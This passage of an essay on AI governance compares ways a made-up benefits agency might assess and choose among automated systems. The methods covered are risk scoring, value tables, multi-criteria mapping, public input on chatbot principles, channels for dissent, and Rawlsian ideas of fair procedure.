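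California did better, at least in hearing people's concerns. When the state began ranking its environmental risks in 1992, participants asked for a committee on environmental justice. The committee argued that ranking risks by size gave too little weight to communities that bore more than their share, and the distribution of risks then got more attention in the project. An agency that listened like this might discover what was wrong with System C before buying it.

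There is little evidence that this approach works. The National Academies admit that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples, and that parts of the process have no clear definition of success. They also accept that it can be expensive, and recommend an extensive effort only for the relatively few decisions likely to cause serious conflict. Someone has to predict which decisions those are, and may overlook the ones that harm people who have never complained.

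### Without bias, but with values

A recent proposal focuses on the assessors instead. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) note that the US government now wants AI systems to be "free from ideological bias". The policy is about what AI models tell people, but Murphy and Matthews think organisations should also assess AI risks more objectively. They cite research showing that people tend to underestimate risks, especially when a high rating would delay their project. People also stick to the first number they hear and give too much weight to incidents that are easy to remember.

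Murphy and Matthews break likelihood and impact into 64 factors that an assessor can check. Instead of guessing how likely a biased decision is, she looks up whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is, and how often similar incidents have happened. As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at one out of five and rises by one for every relevant factor. A possible leak of sensitive data gets an impact of four if the system has many users and the data are both very sensitive and very valuable. The assessor then calculates:

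risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

Control effectiveness is a rating from one to five for how well the safeguards work. Suppose the benefits agency rates the likelihood of a leak of medical records at three and the impact at four. If it rates its safeguards at three, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.4, the score is 3 × 4 × 0.4 = 4.8. A safeguard rating of four lowers the score to 2.4, and a rating of five lowers it to zero, however harmful the leak would be. An optimistic manager could make a risk disappear from the scores with one generous rating, which is the kind of mistake the method is meant to prevent.

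Even so, the list of factors should be useful. An assessor who has to look for past incidents of bias is more likely to notice which people System C refuses, and an auditor can check the assessor's evidence. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that organisations still need to test whether the method improves real decisions.

Removing bias would not remove values. A caseworker who vividly remembers one family's eviction may overestimate how often wrongful refusals lead to evictions, a bias that the records can correct. She may also think that making one family homeless is worse than delaying a thousand payments by a day, and no record could prove her wrong. Similarly, an official who fears System B may know that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and still think the disaster should count for more than its average harm, though a psychologist might call the fear an irrational reaction to a dramatic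 event.

The method also contains value judgements. If every factor adds one point, "very valuable data" counts as much as "very sensitive data", which would suit a bank better than a psychiatric patient. Murphy and Matthews tell organisations to focus on harms that matter enough to their stakeholders, objectives and regulators to justify action, and someone has to decide what counts as enough. They accept this, writing that eliminating subjective judgement "is neither possible nor desirable".

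### One choice, four sets of values

An agency that can't remove values from its assessment can report what follows from several different values. Suppose it asks four people to rank its three systems. The last column of the table gives their rankings if System A refuses 230 people a year instead of 200, still at random.

| What the person wants | What she compares | Ranking | Ranking if A refuses 230 |
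|---|---|---|---|
| The least expected harm | expected refusals per year | A, B and C tie | B and C tie, then A |
| No catastrophe | refusals in the worst possible year | A and C tie, then B | C, then A, then B |
| Priority for the worst-off group | the highest risk that any community bears | A and B tie, then C | B, then A, then C |
| No unequal treatment | whether the system singles out a group | A and B allowed, C forbidden | A and B allowed, C forbidden |

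With the original figures, none of the four people ranks anything above System A, so the agency can choose it without deciding who is right. It can also reject System C as long as A is available, because two of them rank C below A and nobody ranks it higher.

If A is not for sale, they no longer agree. The person who fears a catastrophe prefers C to B, the person concerned about the worst-off group prefers B to C, and the fourth person won't accept C. More testing wouldn't settle this, because they already agree about what each system does.

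Even the agreement on System A depends on how many people it refuses and whom the agency asked. If it refuses 230 people, each system is somebody's last choice. A fifth person, who wants claimants to share the same fate, would put System B first because it pays everyone or no one. A stricter reading of the fourth person's rule might also put System B first, since System A treats two people with equally valid claims differently, though at random.

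The table is still worth making because it separates choices that need an argument about values from choices that don't. An official who picks System B over System C can no longer present the decision as a technical one. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, complain that risk-based rules can leave open "the question of risk to what values". A table like this at least gives the decision-maker several answers to consider.

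### Mapping a disagreement

Multi-criteria mapping does the same exercise with real people instead of the four the agency invented. According to the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping*, each participant starts with a list of core options and can redefine them or add more. She then chooses her own criteria and gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each. She weights the criteria only at the end, and the interviewer records her reasons throughout.

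In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) used the method during the British controversy over genetically modified (GM) food. They asked participants to compare growing GM oilseed rape with other ways of farming. Stirling and Mayer argue that official procedures neglect many possible effects of a technology and leave out important points of view. In later work, they compared the mapping with Europe's system for regulating GM crops and concluded that the official risk assessment framed the subject too narrowly. They recommend that assessors consider benefits, justifications and alternatives, and map people's views instead of prescribing a single solution.

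A made-up case from the benefits agency shows what such a map can reveal. The lawyer and the budget officer score System A and caseworkers from 0 to 100. They agree on both options' scores for wrongful refusals, but each adds a second criterion.

| Participant and criterion | Weight | System A | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer: claimants get an explanation | 60% | 10–30 | 70–90 |
| Lawyer: few wrongful refusals | 40% | 50–70 | 30–60 |
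| **Lawyer's total** | | **26–46** | **54–78** |
| Officer: low cost | 70% | 70–90 | 20–30 |
| Officer: few wrongful refusals | 30% | 50–70 | 30–60 |
| **Officer's total** | | **64–84** | **23–39** |

Each person would make the same choice even if their favourite got its pessimistic scores and its rival got its optimistic ones. They might have spent months arguing about the software's error rate, even though they agree on it. If System A never refused anyone wrongly, its total for the lawyer would rise only to 46–58, still mostly below the caseworkers' total. She would be much more likely to change her mind if the software gave claimants a proper explanation.

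Researchers have since used multi-criteria mapping on subjects including obesity, groundwater in Africa and geoengineering (University of Sussex, *Multicriteria Mapping*). In a related method, deliberative mapping, specialists and citizens go through the same appraisal (Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, *Deliberative mapping*, 2007). Involve's *Deliberative Mapping* points out that experts and policymakers will probably have drawn up the options beforehand. Participants can then rate the options however they like, but someone else has already decided which ones deserve attention.

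### A thousand people and a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried public input on a larger scale. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. Software sorted them into two camps by how they had voted. The organisers wrote principles from statements that both camps supported, and trained a model on them.

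The public's principles overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic had written, so asking people made a difference. But the organisers left out statements that divided the camps, such as one saying the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another saying it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

This method is a sensible way to find common ground, but it doesn't settle conflicts well. If the benefits agency used it, both camps would probably support "avoid wrongful refusals" and "protect people's data". The finished list would leave out whether to risk a catastrophe to protect a minority, the disagreement that stops the agency from choosing between Systems B and C. The experiment was also about how a chatbot should behave, which is easier to discuss in one sentence than how much risk the public should bear.

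### Channels for dissent

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, expect agreement to be harder to reach. They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Dobbe and colleagues argue that developers face such choices throughout their work, that mathematics can't resolve them, and that the people affected should help resolve them.

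They therefore want developers to open channels for dissent at each stage:

- When developers define the problem, they have to include enough points of view and still reach a decision.
- When they choose what the model will represent, they can leave out something people care about, or include something that people don't want a computer to judge.
- When they test the system, they have to check that it meets its specification and also that it works safely among real people.
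- After launch, people need a way to leave the system (exit) or to change it (voice).

Claimants can't take their claim to another benefits agency, so exit is nearly useless to them unless the agency offers a caseworker instead. They need a voice, and an ordinary complaints form may not provide one. If the form asks only for the date of the error and the amount lost, a claimant who objects to software reading her messages has nowhere to say so. A channel for dissent would let her object to the specification itself. This would bring the process closer to neutrality in effect, because the agency would receive her objection in a form she recognised.

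Dobbe and colleagues add that if people still disagree after discussing the design, developers should keep the option of not building the system. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no trial of it. They also don't specify how much dissent should stop a project. A competitor could block any project if one objection were enough, but objections would be little more than advice if developers could overrule all of them.

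### Does a fair procedure need neutral content?

Perhaps the agency can look for a fair way to make the decision instead of a neutral assessment. John Rawls distinguished several ways in which a procedure can be fair. When two people share a cake, everyone knows that equal slices are fair, and having one person cut and the other choose produces them. A criminal trial also has a right answer, but even a well-run court sometimes reaches the wrong one. A series of fair bets has no right answer apart from the procedure, so any result is fair if the players bet freely and nobody cheated.

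Counting wrongful refusals is like a trial, since there is a fact to find and the agency may get it wrong. Deciding how many to tolerate is closer to the bets, because the lawyer and the officer have no agreed standard for the right number. Whether their choice is fair therefore depends largely on how they make it.

Liberals in Rawls's tradition think the two could accept a procedure for reasons they share. The agency might publish its assumptions, hear from claimants, give reasons for its decision and allow appeals. Either the lawyer or the officer may lose a given decision, so each has reason to want a hearing when she loses. That reason doesn't depend on how bad a wrongful refusal is. The procedure would still reflect values, such as openness and equal standing, but it could be neutral in justification.

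Critics reply that whoever designs the procedure has already taken sides. For example, suppose System A refuses 230 people, and the four people in the earlier table vote on each pair of systems, abstaining when they have no preference. System B beats both A and C by two votes to one. If the agency invites two more people whose main fear is a catastrophe, System C wins instead, beating A by four votes to two and B by three votes to two, even though it refuses only members of one minority. If the agency requires unanimity, no system wins and the agency keeps whatever it has now, which could also be System C.

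The list of options matters just as much. None of the four could choose caseworkers, because the agency asked only about software. *Understanding Risk* describes a more open approach used in Florida. More than 100 natural and social scientists began by asking what condition they wanted the Everglades to be in, instead of estimating the risks of a fixed set of policies. They came up with options nobody had considered.

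Despite these objections, some procedures are fairer than others. An agency that draws participants by lot, pays them for their time and lets them add options has much less control over the result than one that invites its own suppliers. It can also set the voting rule before anyone knows who would win under it. Participants can then dispute the agency's choices about the process too, though at some point they have to stop so that the process can go ahead.

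People can also reject the values behind a procedure. Mulligan, who had worked in federal AI policy, and Bamberger praise the Biden administration for building public participation into that policy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. Trump's supporters could answer that an election is also public participation, and that it involved far more people than any consultation.

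The hardest person to satisfy is the claimant who thinks the agency has no right to read her messages. She may accept that the agency invited the right people, offered them every option and counted their votes honestly. If they approve the software, she will still say it wrongs her, because she objects to anyone voting on it. The agency could exclude such software before the discussion begins, but then the officer would complain that it had decided the most important question without him.
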